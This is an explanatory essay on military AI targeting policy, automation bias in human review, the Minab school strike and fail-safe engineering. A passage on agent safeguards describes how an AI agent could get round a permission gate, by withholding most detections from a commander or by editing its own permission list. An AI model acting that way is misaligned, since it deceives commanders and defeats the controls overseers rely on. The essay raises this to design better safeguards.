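On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive, which the department must then review every year. CSIS notes that this is the first fixed revision cycle the policy has had since 2012.

The memorandum is mainly about deploying AI quickly. It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make the most advanced commercial models widely available. Suppliers must not be able to switch off or alter a system without the government's approval. The memorandum also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing.

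Of the memorandum's definitions, that of controllability is the most relevant to human judgment. A controllable system is one whose operation and outcomes people can monitor, and on which they can "take corrective action as needed". A system could meet this definition if a supervisor can veto its actions, and perhaps also if an operator can correct it after a bad strike. The memorandum calls for accountability and for AI that respects the chain of command, which it defines as the succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control, but it does not use the phrase "human judgment". Respect for the chain of command could be a guarantee that machines will never take over command, or a weaker test that a weapon passes whenever a properly authorised person has switched it on.

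The memorandum separately orders a policy, also within 90 days, on the use of AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for the command and control of forces. This order may matter more for targeting software, because the policy could cover Maven and Agent Network, which the weapons directive mostly does not cover. The memorandum also rescinds its Biden-era predecessor, National Security Memorandum 25, and the guidance that accompanied it.

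A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent the defence secretary six questions about the revision and asked for answers by 26 June. Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including mistakes that begin with "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". Such mistakes are outside the scope of the existing directive. He also asked whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory, and who in the department was responsible for limiting harm to civilians.

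Gallego's questions rest on a strategic argument. American forces depend on bases and overflight rights in other countries, and a host government might restrict or withdraw those rights if an autonomous weapon killed civilians there. An adversary who understood this could try to cause such an accident by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded hastily. Gallego offers no example of anyone attempting this, but the risk gives commanders a military reason to want slow reviews, in addition to the humanitarian one. When NOTUS spoke to Gallego the following week, the senator had received no reply.

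Later in June, the Russian news site Life.ru reported that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine, a separate body of guidance, and expected AI to play a more important part in future. The item, *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), summarises a Bloomberg report based on internal Pentagon documents. Its headline, which translates as "The Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets for strikes in future wars", goes further than the summary. A more important part could equally mean that software ranks and nominates more targets for officers to approve. That would need no change to Directive 3000.09, which hardly restricts such use now.

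The revised directive does not appear to have been published by early December, three months after the deadline. The department may have missed the date or issued a text without releasing it, so outsiders can still examine only the 2023 version. Meanwhile, the department is setting up the command that will use autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that schedules the nomination of the command's first permanent commander by 7 January and initial operations by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The milestones Vincent lists do not include a new directive.

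### What Congress might write into law

Congress passes a defence authorization act each year, and the bills for fiscal 2027 took two different approaches to the directive. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the more demanding version, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. These rules began as a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the main text. The committee reported the full bill to the Senate on 15 June, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026).

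The Senate text repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or end an engagement, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system must give them enough data to monitor it and must record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The bill would also write the directive's reviews into law, set criteria for testing, create a repository of incidents, and bar AI from making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

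NOTUS objects that the bill never details what human judgment would look like, while Liang writes that the committee tried to elaborate on it. Both descriptions are fair, because the list specifies what the system must allow but not what its operator must do. A system with a stop button, a live data feed and full records would satisfy every item on the list even if its operator approved every proposal without reading it.

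According to NOTUS, one clause of the bill would forbid the use of AI to plan military attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Planning is decision support, so the clause would extend that standard for the first time to some of the software that the weapons directive doesn't cover.

The committee still supports autonomous weapons. It urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and elsewhere in the bill it recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems. The testing requirements would depend heavily on the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. If that cut went through, the office would have far fewer people to handle the additional work required by the law.

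The House version is shorter. Liang reports that it would instruct the Pentagon to update its own policy while considering many of the same issues, but would leave the substance to the department. A summary from the House Armed Services Committee lists the provision as Section 1513, in the title on cyberspace, alongside a programme for reporting AI incidents. The committee approved the bill on 5 June, the same day the president signed the memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

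Cooper and Burke (2026) show in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate version under discussion was still the committee's. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress pressed for strong safeguards in the final act.

A compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on 8 December. Its first two titles, on procurement and on research and testing, include sections on standards for networked autonomous weapons against small drones and "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed ships, but no section heading there mentions human judgment or the review of autonomous weapons. The Senate's requirements may still have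 survived in a later title, since the House had placed its own provision in Title XV of its bill.

The Senate and House versions differ in who could change the rule. If the Senate's version became law, a deputy secretary could no longer drop the reviews by rewriting a directive, although Congress might keep a waiver. Under the House's version, the Pentagon would have to produce a new policy but could decide most of its contents.

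### Britain, NATO, China and the UN talks

Other governments draw the boundary differently, and Britain's rules cover both advisory software and weapons. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, applies to AI across British defence and turns five ethical principles into duties for the teams that build, buy and use it. Each defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for compliance. For weapons, British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" whenever a system identifies, selects and attacks targets. That term is about as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate". But the ministry's AI rules would apply to a British targeting tool whether or not it counted as part of a weapon.

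The six principles of responsible use in NATO's 2021 AI strategy are also general. They include "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They apply to every kind of AI, which began to matter in practice in 2025, when the alliance acquired its own version of Maven. But NATO has no body that can stop a member from fielding a system, so in practice the principles' force depends on each member's national rules.

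China supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but only on a narrowly defined class of them. Its 2022 paper for the UN talks described unacceptable autonomous weapons by five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout the whole process, cannot be stopped once activated, strike indiscriminately, and learn on their own in ways people don't expect. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, as the paper seems to intend, then adding an off switch makes it acceptable. Few armed forces would want a weapon that met the whole description, so such a ban would restrict China very little.

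The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, a growing number of states and campaigners want autonomous weapons regulated or banned on ethical grounds. Many of them ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or aimed at people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them. It also wanted a person to be able to supervise these weapons and step in.

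The United States has resisted the phrase "meaningful human control". In a 2018 working paper it argued that the aim should be to make machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and that close manual control does not always achieve this. The argument has some force, because the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 made the decision to fire itself, according to the British account. By 2025 the negotiators' draft had combined the terms "judgement" and "control" in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

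The group's mandate ran up to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so any party present, including the United States and Russia, can block a binding standard there. The General Assembly decides by vote, and in December 2024 it called for further consultations on autonomous weapons, with 166 states in favour. A majority there can start a negotiation, but it can't bind states that refuse to sign the resulting treaty.

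### Flexibility against enforceability

The case for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is that a single rule has to fit very different situations. If the law required a person to approve every engagement, the ship's crew with 30 seconds to respond would have to break it or let missiles through. Changing technology makes it even harder to write one rule. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI may be outdated after six months, and Horowitz told the same outlet that the 2023 directive was drafted to adapt to new technologies.

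Supporters of meaningful human control can reply that they are not asking for approval of every shot. The Red Cross limits would allow the ship's defences to fire automatically because they target missiles rather than people and operate briefly, close to the ship, with an operator watching. The directive already exempts much the same defences from senior review, for much the same reasons. The sharper disagreement is over weapons that target people and those that roam widely for a long time. The Red Cross would prohibit the first and tightly limit the second, whereas American officials could approve both.

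Critics also argue that the American standard is too flexible to rule out any weapon, because it provides no measure for proving that a deployed system's level of human judgment was inappropriate. The best reply is that the review procedure makes the standard enforceable. It requires two reviews with named officials and written criteria, and skipping either without a waiver is a clear breach. This reply seems right but incomplete, and the reviews probably discipline programme managers more than the wording of a treaty would.

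But the procedure binds the Pentagon only as long as the Pentagon, or the president, wants it to. The Pentagon reviews its own weapons, grants the waivers and declines to discuss individual cases. In June the president ordered the whole policy rewritten in three months. Horowitz is not much worried by the rewrite, because he trusts the armed forces to insist on weapons that work reliably. That trust is well founded where a failure would hurt the forces themselves, as friendly fire does. It is less reassuring when the people at risk are civilians, or when an error can pass for a success, as when a strike destroys the building listed in the database but the listing is wrong. Even Horowitz would like Congress to enshrine "the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force.

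A treaty requiring meaningful human control would be hard to enforce. "Meaningful" is no more exact than "appropriate", and outsiders would have to check compliance. Inspectors cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for approval, and its owner could change the setting after they leave. Advocates answer that a treaty can regulate things that leave more evidence, such as the kinds of target a weapon is built for or the hours it stays active, and that states often follow a norm without inspection. Such rules would help with weapons, but they would do little about a headquarters program that shows the commander three detections out of fifty, because the UN talks, like the directive, are about weapons.

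The Senate's planning clause covers such a program, as do the broader British and NATO principles. But none of them specifies what a targeting officer with little more than a minute per decision must look at, or be able to find out, before an approval counts as judgment.

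## Whether human approval catches machine errors

The case for human approval is that a machine's mistake has to get past a person before it can kill anyone. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that this may not be enough, as Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported. The case rests on four premises:

1. Every strike passes a person.
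2. That person has information the machine did not supply.
3. There is time to use it.
4. Refusing is possible in practice.

A person nearly always approves a planned strike before it happens, except when weapons are in automatic mode, as the Patriot batteries were in 2003. But the approver reviews only what the software puts forward. Researchers distinguish between errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. An approver has some chance of catching wrong advice, but if the software has failed to mark a building as a school, nothing on the screen prompts the approver to ask whether it is one.

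The other premises concern what people know, how much time they have and what they feel able to do. Experiments provide some evidence about the first, but very little about the other two.

### What people do with a machine's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. After most answers, an adviser gave a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

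When the adviser was an AI, people with the least background in AI switched their answers 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain the higher rate in the middle group as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. People who know nothing about AI are wary of it, and people who know a lot have learned where it fails.

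But switching isn't the same as automation bias, since some of those switches corrected a mistake. The participants also did little better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds when guessing would have given 2.5. Taking advice may be sensible for someone that unsure. The study is therefore better evidence of who relies on AI than of who relies on it too much.

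*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a later experiment, run in May 2025, in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. It compares them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The paper measures automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of those rounds, against 9.0 percent for the comparison group. In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

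These figures allow a rough estimate of how many machine errors a reviewer would catch. Cadets got 77 percent of their practice rounds right. If they did as well in the real rounds, then given 100 wrong recommendations, they would start with the right answer 77 times, abandon it about 8 times, and so catch about 69 errors. The public, who got 52 percent of practice rounds right, would catch about 34. The cadets' figure is probably too high, because the real rounds had a time limit and the practice rounds did not.

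On this estimate, most of the cadets' failures to catch errors had little to do with deference to the machine. In 23 of the 31 misses, the cadet had already made the same mistake as the AI, so its agreement gave the cadet no reason to reconsider. A reviewer who is good at resisting bad advice can still approve a bad target if both the reviewer and the AI misread the picture.

The experiment also gave reviewers easier conditions than a targeting cell would. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an analyst using Maven sees the yellow box and the image together. About half the recommendations were wrong, which gave participants a reason to stay alert. A fielded system would be right far more often, and that may make its users less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias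 errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The experiment's design could not test errors of omission.

Paul Lushenko's surveys of American cadets and service members measure attitudes toward AI. One is a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge invented options whose features vary at random, so that a researcher can see which features change their minds. Kahn and colleagues summarise the findings as trust in AI in theory, combined with a "conservative understanding" of how people should use and oversee it. That is mildly reassuring about what soldiers want from these systems, but a survey of attitudes can't show whether the same soldiers would notice a wrong label when tired.

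### When people trust the machine too little

People also reject correct advice from machines, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that, in the easier rounds, cadets rejected correct AI advice 44.4 percent of the time and the public did so 45.1 percent of the time. Taken literally, the reported rates mean that cadets rejected correct advice more than ten times as often as they accepted incorrect advice.

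That comparison is doubtful. The article says the analysis kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it seems to include nearly all rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had advice of any kind, and the analysis has 516. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected the advice, and the true rate of aversion could be much lower than reported. The automation-bias figures do not have this problem, because a participant could only follow wrong advice by changing the answer.

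The USS Vincennes is a much-cited military example of under-trust. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, the cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used, and the cruiser's crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output.

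The Navy's investigation described something closer to misreading. Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. Nobody seems to have overruled an identification of the aircraft as an airliner. The consoles showed altitude as a number without marking whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare readings over time during a gun battle. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted what the crew saw.

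On either account, the ship had a human in the loop and correct data, and the error was human. Aegis would not have fired if the captain had done nothing. The case also shows why counting a human and a machine as two independent checks is misleading. The captain, who had to approve the shot, relied on sailors reading a display, so a misreading at one console reached him. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was following the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat.

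Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that a human in the loop can create "a false sense of security". Her example is the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer does better without their input. The example works for launches because crews have made a great many of them and everyone can see at once whether the aircraft flew. In targeting, the people who approved a strike may never learn whether the system labeled the target correctly, so it is much harder to know when they should leave the decision to the machine.

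### How long a reviewer has

Even a competent reviewer with other sources to consult needs enough time to check each target. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that software nominates 200 targets an hour and one reviewer has to approve or refuse each of them. The reviewer has 18 seconds per nomination. If 5 percent of the nominations are wrong, ten bad ones arrive every hour, and a reviewer who catches 60 percent of them still lets four through.

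The reviewer approves *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) bad nominations each hour, where *N* is the number of nominations per hour, *e* the share that are wrong and *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches. The table applies this formula to a range of invented numbers.

| Situation | Nominations per hour | Seconds for each | Wrong | Wrong ones caught | Bad nominations approved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
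| Starting case | 200 | 18 | 5% | 60% | 4 |
| Better software, less watchful reviewer | 200 | 18 | 2% | 30% | 2.8 |
| The same, at three times the pace | 600 | 6 | 2% | 30% | 8.4 |
| Half the pace, more careful reviewer | 100 | 36 | 5% | 80% | 1 |
| A second, fully independent reviewer | 200 | 18 | 5% | 60% each | 1.6 |

Better software reduces the number of errors that get through, even when it makes the reviewer less watchful. But the reviewer stops only 1.2 bad nominations an hour instead of six, so human review has become a weaker safeguard. If commanders use the better software to work three times as fast, more than twice as many errors get through as before the software improved.

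The reviewer will also refuse some good targets. If the reviewer refuses 5 percent of the 190 correct nominations in the starting case, that blocks nine or ten good targets an hour, along with the six bad ones. A superior who checked the refusals would find that most were mistaken, which could put pressure on the reviewer to refuse less often, even though the reviewer is preventing six wrongful strikes an hour.

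Real figures for *e* and *c* are scarce. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30 percent of the time. These data are old for this technology, and they describe labels on images, which pass further checks before anyone nominates a target. Even so, a commander would need evidence to claim an error rate of 5 percent.

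The totals from the Iran war also don't show how long anyone spent on a target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour for the whole force, but the number of reviewers is not public. Many of the targets had also been on lists for years. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the time available for review was "exceedingly small", but gave no figure (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

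The best-known figure comes from Gaza. Lavender is an Israeli system that, according to press reports, rated people by how likely they were to be militants. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner site Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that the army knew about one in ten of its identifications to be wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, in a check that often came down to confirming that the target was a man. If those figures are right, some 3,700 of the people marked were not militants, and a check of a person's sex would have cleared very few of them. (Being marked did not mean that the army attacked the person.)

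The Israeli army denied the central claims, saying that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Drawing on a Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues write that the report of reviews lasting seconds was "likely incorrect" and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

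Neither the army nor its critics have published records of approval times, so the dispute over the 20 seconds is unresolved. The doubts that Kahn and colleagues raise do not make the system safe, because the rule that reviewers apply can itself cause errors. If commanders accept a one-in-ten chance of error, a conscientious officer who applies that threshold will approve the wrong people at that rate, even without automation bias. More time per name would help only if the officer were allowed to apply a stricter standard than the commander's.

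### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from the 156 given by O'Connor, 120 of them children, to the 182 reported by Iranian state media. Many people blamed AI almost immediately.

The inquiries' reported findings cover who fired and what they were aiming at, but leave open whether software proposed the target, so they establish less than the public argument suggests. A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official quoted by Michigan Public (2026), and a formal investigation followed. Its findings went to US Central Command in April, and the Pentagon had not released them by late November. Experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September that the school building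 was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. They found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The Trump administration rejected the report.

Most of what is known about the cause comes from officials speaking anonymously to the press. A letter from 25 Democratic senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), summarises the reports. In 2019, an analyst noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the database planners use to develop targets. Others reviewed the site several more times, but nobody updated its database entry. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the database dates from the 1980s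 and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

Other reports concern the approval itself. Sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The warnings were built into the target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

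On AI's part in the strike, the accounts conflict:

- O'Connor cites media reports in which US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI.
- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, quotes former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame the human analysts who compiled the target lists.
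- The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models were to blame. It added that Claude, the Anthropic model used with Maven, helps to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. The Decoder, by contrast, writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

There is better evidence of AI's role in the campaign as a whole. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. But that does not show that Maven proposed this building, and an old database entry and ignored warnings would be enough to explain the strike without it. It is plausible but unproven that AI contributed indirectly, by letting the force attack so many targets in one day that commanders felt they could not stop to re-verify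 them. The unreleased investigation may show what part AI played in the strike.

The strike counts against human approval whichever account is right. Albergotti's sources describe the compound around the school as a deliberate target rather than a fleeting one, which reviewers would have looked at again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The information that would have saved the school was in the analyst's note and in Iranian business listings, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. People had time to catch the error, but the information did not reach the person approving the strike in a form that stopped it.

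Albergotti argues that AI would probably have caught the error, since software can compare old and new images or search the internet for a school at a given location. He may well be right, but in the procedure he describes, reviewers send a target for computer analysis only when they have noticed something odd, so the check depends on someone already suspecting a problem. Intelligence staff can also test the accuracy of the information behind a target in a voluntary step called target vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for it.

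Minab also raises the question of whether reviewers can refuse. If the CNN account is right, senior commanders set the warnings aside, so a junior reviewer who objected would have been opposing them. None of the experiments involves similar pressure; a participant who ignores the adviser in an aircraft quiz, for example, loses nothing. Psychological research gives a small reason to expect a bias towards refusal. People tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which should make refusing feel safer, though a command that counts targets struck could easily reverse that.

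### Ways to make approval more than a signature

Training has the most direct experimental support of any remedy, but that support is weak. West Point cadets, who are taught about AI, resisted wrong advice better than the public did. But the academy selects its students, and the cadets were surveyed three years after the public, when chatbots had made AI widely familiar. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training made the difference. The cadets were also young, rested volunteers, so their performance might not carry over to war.

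The cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response to testing as good calibration, and relying more on better-tested advisers is a good habit. In the experiment, though, the recommendations were random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. Officers with this habit therefore depend on the testing behind the label being sound.

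Independent second sources address the larger problem, that the reviewer and the machine may share a mistake. In the illustration, a second reviewer with separate information cuts bad approvals from 4 to 1.6 an hour, but one who looks at the same merged display might barely reduce them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users verify the output independently. For Minab, the equivalent would have been linking the 2019 note to the target database. Some targeting experts also want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. US Central Command has tightened its procedures since the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. No results are public. Using AI to check human records reverses the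 usual arrangement, and it seems sensible for this kind of error as long as the checking software does not draw on the same old database.

The case for limiting tempo rests on arithmetic rather than experiments. Commanders object that slower approval lets targets escape. That is a good objection for a missile launcher on a road, but a poor one for a walled compound that has stood in the same place for years. A rule could therefore require fresh verification of every fixed target and keep the fast procedure for moving ones. Slowing the pace may also sacrifice less military advantage than it seems. O'Connor notes that, despite the pace of the strikes, the war was still going on in November, and that in July the head of Central Command reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

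Interfaces that show uncertainty have a mixed record. An indicator of whether the aircraft was climbing might have helped the crew of the Vincennes. At Minab, according to CNN, the system displayed a warning and commanders went ahead anyway. If anyone can click past a warning, the strike still proceeds unless someone acts on it. A stronger safeguard would block an out-of-date entry until a named person had re-verified it. More explanation does not always help either. Kahn and colleagues report that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

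Hardly anyone has measured whether any of this reduces civilian deaths. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early AI-assisted American targeting in Somalia had reduced harm. Its headline says that harm increased when AI arrived, but this correlation could have other causes, such as a change in the number or type of strikes. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions nobody had challenged, and that AI which only copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. He said tools to prevent it are rare because armed forces seldom ask for them.

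## Fail-safes and who can stop the system

Some errors will get past a reviewer, and others will appear only after approval, when a sensor breaks or a radio link drops. A fail-safe is a design that brings the system to a predefined, less dangerous state in either case. On railways, for example, a signal stays green only while a current flows through the rails ahead, so a cut wire turns it red and the train stops.

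Stopping works as a fail-safe on a railway because a stationary train is usually safe. An airliner cannot stop in mid-flight, so its makers fit several flight computers so that the others keep working if one breaks. This is called fail-operational design: the system keeps working after a fault, perhaps with reduced abilities. An off switch is cruder than either approach because it does nothing until somebody notices a problem and presses it, and the system may be just as dangerous once it is off.

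A fail-safe needs a way to detect a fault, a safer state to move the system to, and a way of getting there that still works after the fault. The Senate's defence bill uses the term more narrowly, for mechanisms that let an operator take manual control. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires clear procedures for operators to deactivate "system functions", which would allow them to stop one function while the rest keep running.

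### How the mechanisms work

Suppose that an armed, uncrewed boat guards a shipping lane beside another state's waters, which it must not enter. (All the numbers here are invented.)

The simplest mechanism is a limit on place and time. Before launch, an operator loads a boundary and an end time into the boat. Once a second, the boat compares its position and clock with these limits, and if it reaches either one, it locks its weapon and turns for home. The software boundary has to lie inside the legal one because the boat takes time to stop. A boat moving at speed *v* and braking at rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), which is 100 metres at 20 metres per second with braking of 2 metres per second squared. The one-second gap between checks adds up to 20 metres, and allowing for a navigation error of 30 metres brings the margin to 150 metres. At half the speed, the margin would be 65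 metres.

An enemy can make the margin unreliable by jamming satellite navigation. If the boat estimates its position and the error grows by a metre a second, ten minutes of jamming adds 600 metres of error. Designers can widen the margin as time passes or treat the loss of the signal as a fault. False navigation signals are worse because the boat may cross the line without its software detecting a problem. A geographic limit also does not protect a ferry that sails inside the permitted area.

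The directive lets a weapon that reaches these limits request input from its operator, but this requires a working link, so designers also need a rule for lost communications. Typically the control station sends a short signal every second or so, and each signal restarts a timer on the boat. If the timer reaches, say, 15 seconds, the boat follows a stored procedure, such as locking its weapon and sailing to a meeting point. The procedure therefore runs even when the radio has failed and a stop command can't reach the boat.

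If the timer is too short, the boat abandons its patrol whenever a large ship blocks the signal, but a 60-second timer lets it travel 1,200 metres without supervision. An enemy can also trigger the fail-safe by jamming the radio. This may end a single patrol, but if the weapon is defending a harbour, it lets the attacker choose when to switch off the defence. Drones that steer themselves over the last stretch are instead designed to continue after losing their link.

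Software agents need limits on what they may do as well as where they may go. The usual method is to give the model no direct access to its tools. To task a satellite, for example, the model writes a request, and a separate program checks it against a list of permitted actions, then carries it out or refuses it. For a more serious action, such as entering a target nomination, the program might also require a code that only an officer's console can issue. This is stronger than instructing the model to ask first, because the restriction holds even if the model fails to follow the instruction.

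A permission gate checks each request separately, so it can miss harm caused by steps that are each permitted. For example, an agent could show a commander only three of fifty detections without making a forbidden request. The agent must also be unable to change the gate, because an agent that can edit the list of permissions can give itself more. Testing is needed to find out how well these limits hold against a capable agent.

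A more ambitious design, the Simplex architecture, pairs a complex controller with a simple one. It is a form of run-time assurance. A neural network might steer a boat through traffic, while a short backup program can only cut the throttle and brake. The backup is simple enough for engineers to verify mathematically. A monitor, also simple, switches control between them. Let *x* be the boat's present state, *u* the network's proposed command, *f*(*x*, *u*) the resulting state, and *R* the set of states from which the backup can still stop the boat in time. The monitor allows *u* only if *f*(*x*, *u*) is in *R*, and otherwise hands control to the backup.

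For instance, suppose the boat is 110 metres from the boundary, heading straight for it at 20 metres per second, and needs 100 metres to stop. In one more second it would be only 90 metres away, so the monitor takes control away from the network now and the boat stops 10 metres short, ignoring navigation error. At 10 metres per second the boat would need only 25 metres to stop, so the network could keep control.

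The method is attractive because nobody has to prove the neural network correct. But it depends on *R*, and defining *R* requires a measurable quantity that separates recoverable states from the rest. Distance and speed work well for steering. No comparable measurement separates a school from a barracks, and a simple program that could reliably tell them apart would make the complex one unnecessary. The closest substitutes are cruder checks, such as the age of a database entry.

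### An air-defence network under attack

Most of these mechanisms assume that stopping is safer than continuing, but this assumption is hard to apply to air defence. For example, several batteries might share one radar picture, and during a missile raid a monitor might detect a conflict between the classification software and one of the radars. Missiles may hit a city if the batteries hold fire, but the batteries may destroy an airliner if they keep firing.

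Rearranged, the earlier comparison of harms favours firing at an unexamined track only if the chance *p* that it is hostile exceeds *F*/(*F* + *H*), where *F* is the harm of destroying the wrong aircraft and *H* the harm of letting a missile through. If the aircraft might be an airliner with 200 people aboard and the missile would kill 50, *p* has to exceed 80 percent. If the aircraft might be a fighter with a crew of two and the missile would kill 200 people in a barracks, one percent is enough. (Deaths are only part of the harm, since shooting down a neutral state's airliner could widen the war.)

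When the classifier has a fault, the crew no longer know *p*, because they cannot tell how far to trust the label. The default therefore has to depend on what they already knew about the air traffic. That knowledge favoured holding fire over Iraq in 2003, but it would favour firing during a mass attack with civil flights grounded.

The other option is to keep the network running through a fault, but spare batteries help less when they share the same software. If a hardware fault disables each of two batteries one percent of the time, independently, both are out only 0.01 percent of the time. If both run the same faulty software, the same raid can defeat both, and the chance of losing both returns to one percent. Real redundancy would need a second battery with a different radar and software, which costs more and complicates training.

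Since neither holding fire nor firing is safe for the network as a whole, designers have to choose a state for each function. One plausible set of choices looks like this:

| Function | Fault | Safer state | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | A radar drops out | Keep its last tracks, marked with their age | The crew works from an ageing picture |
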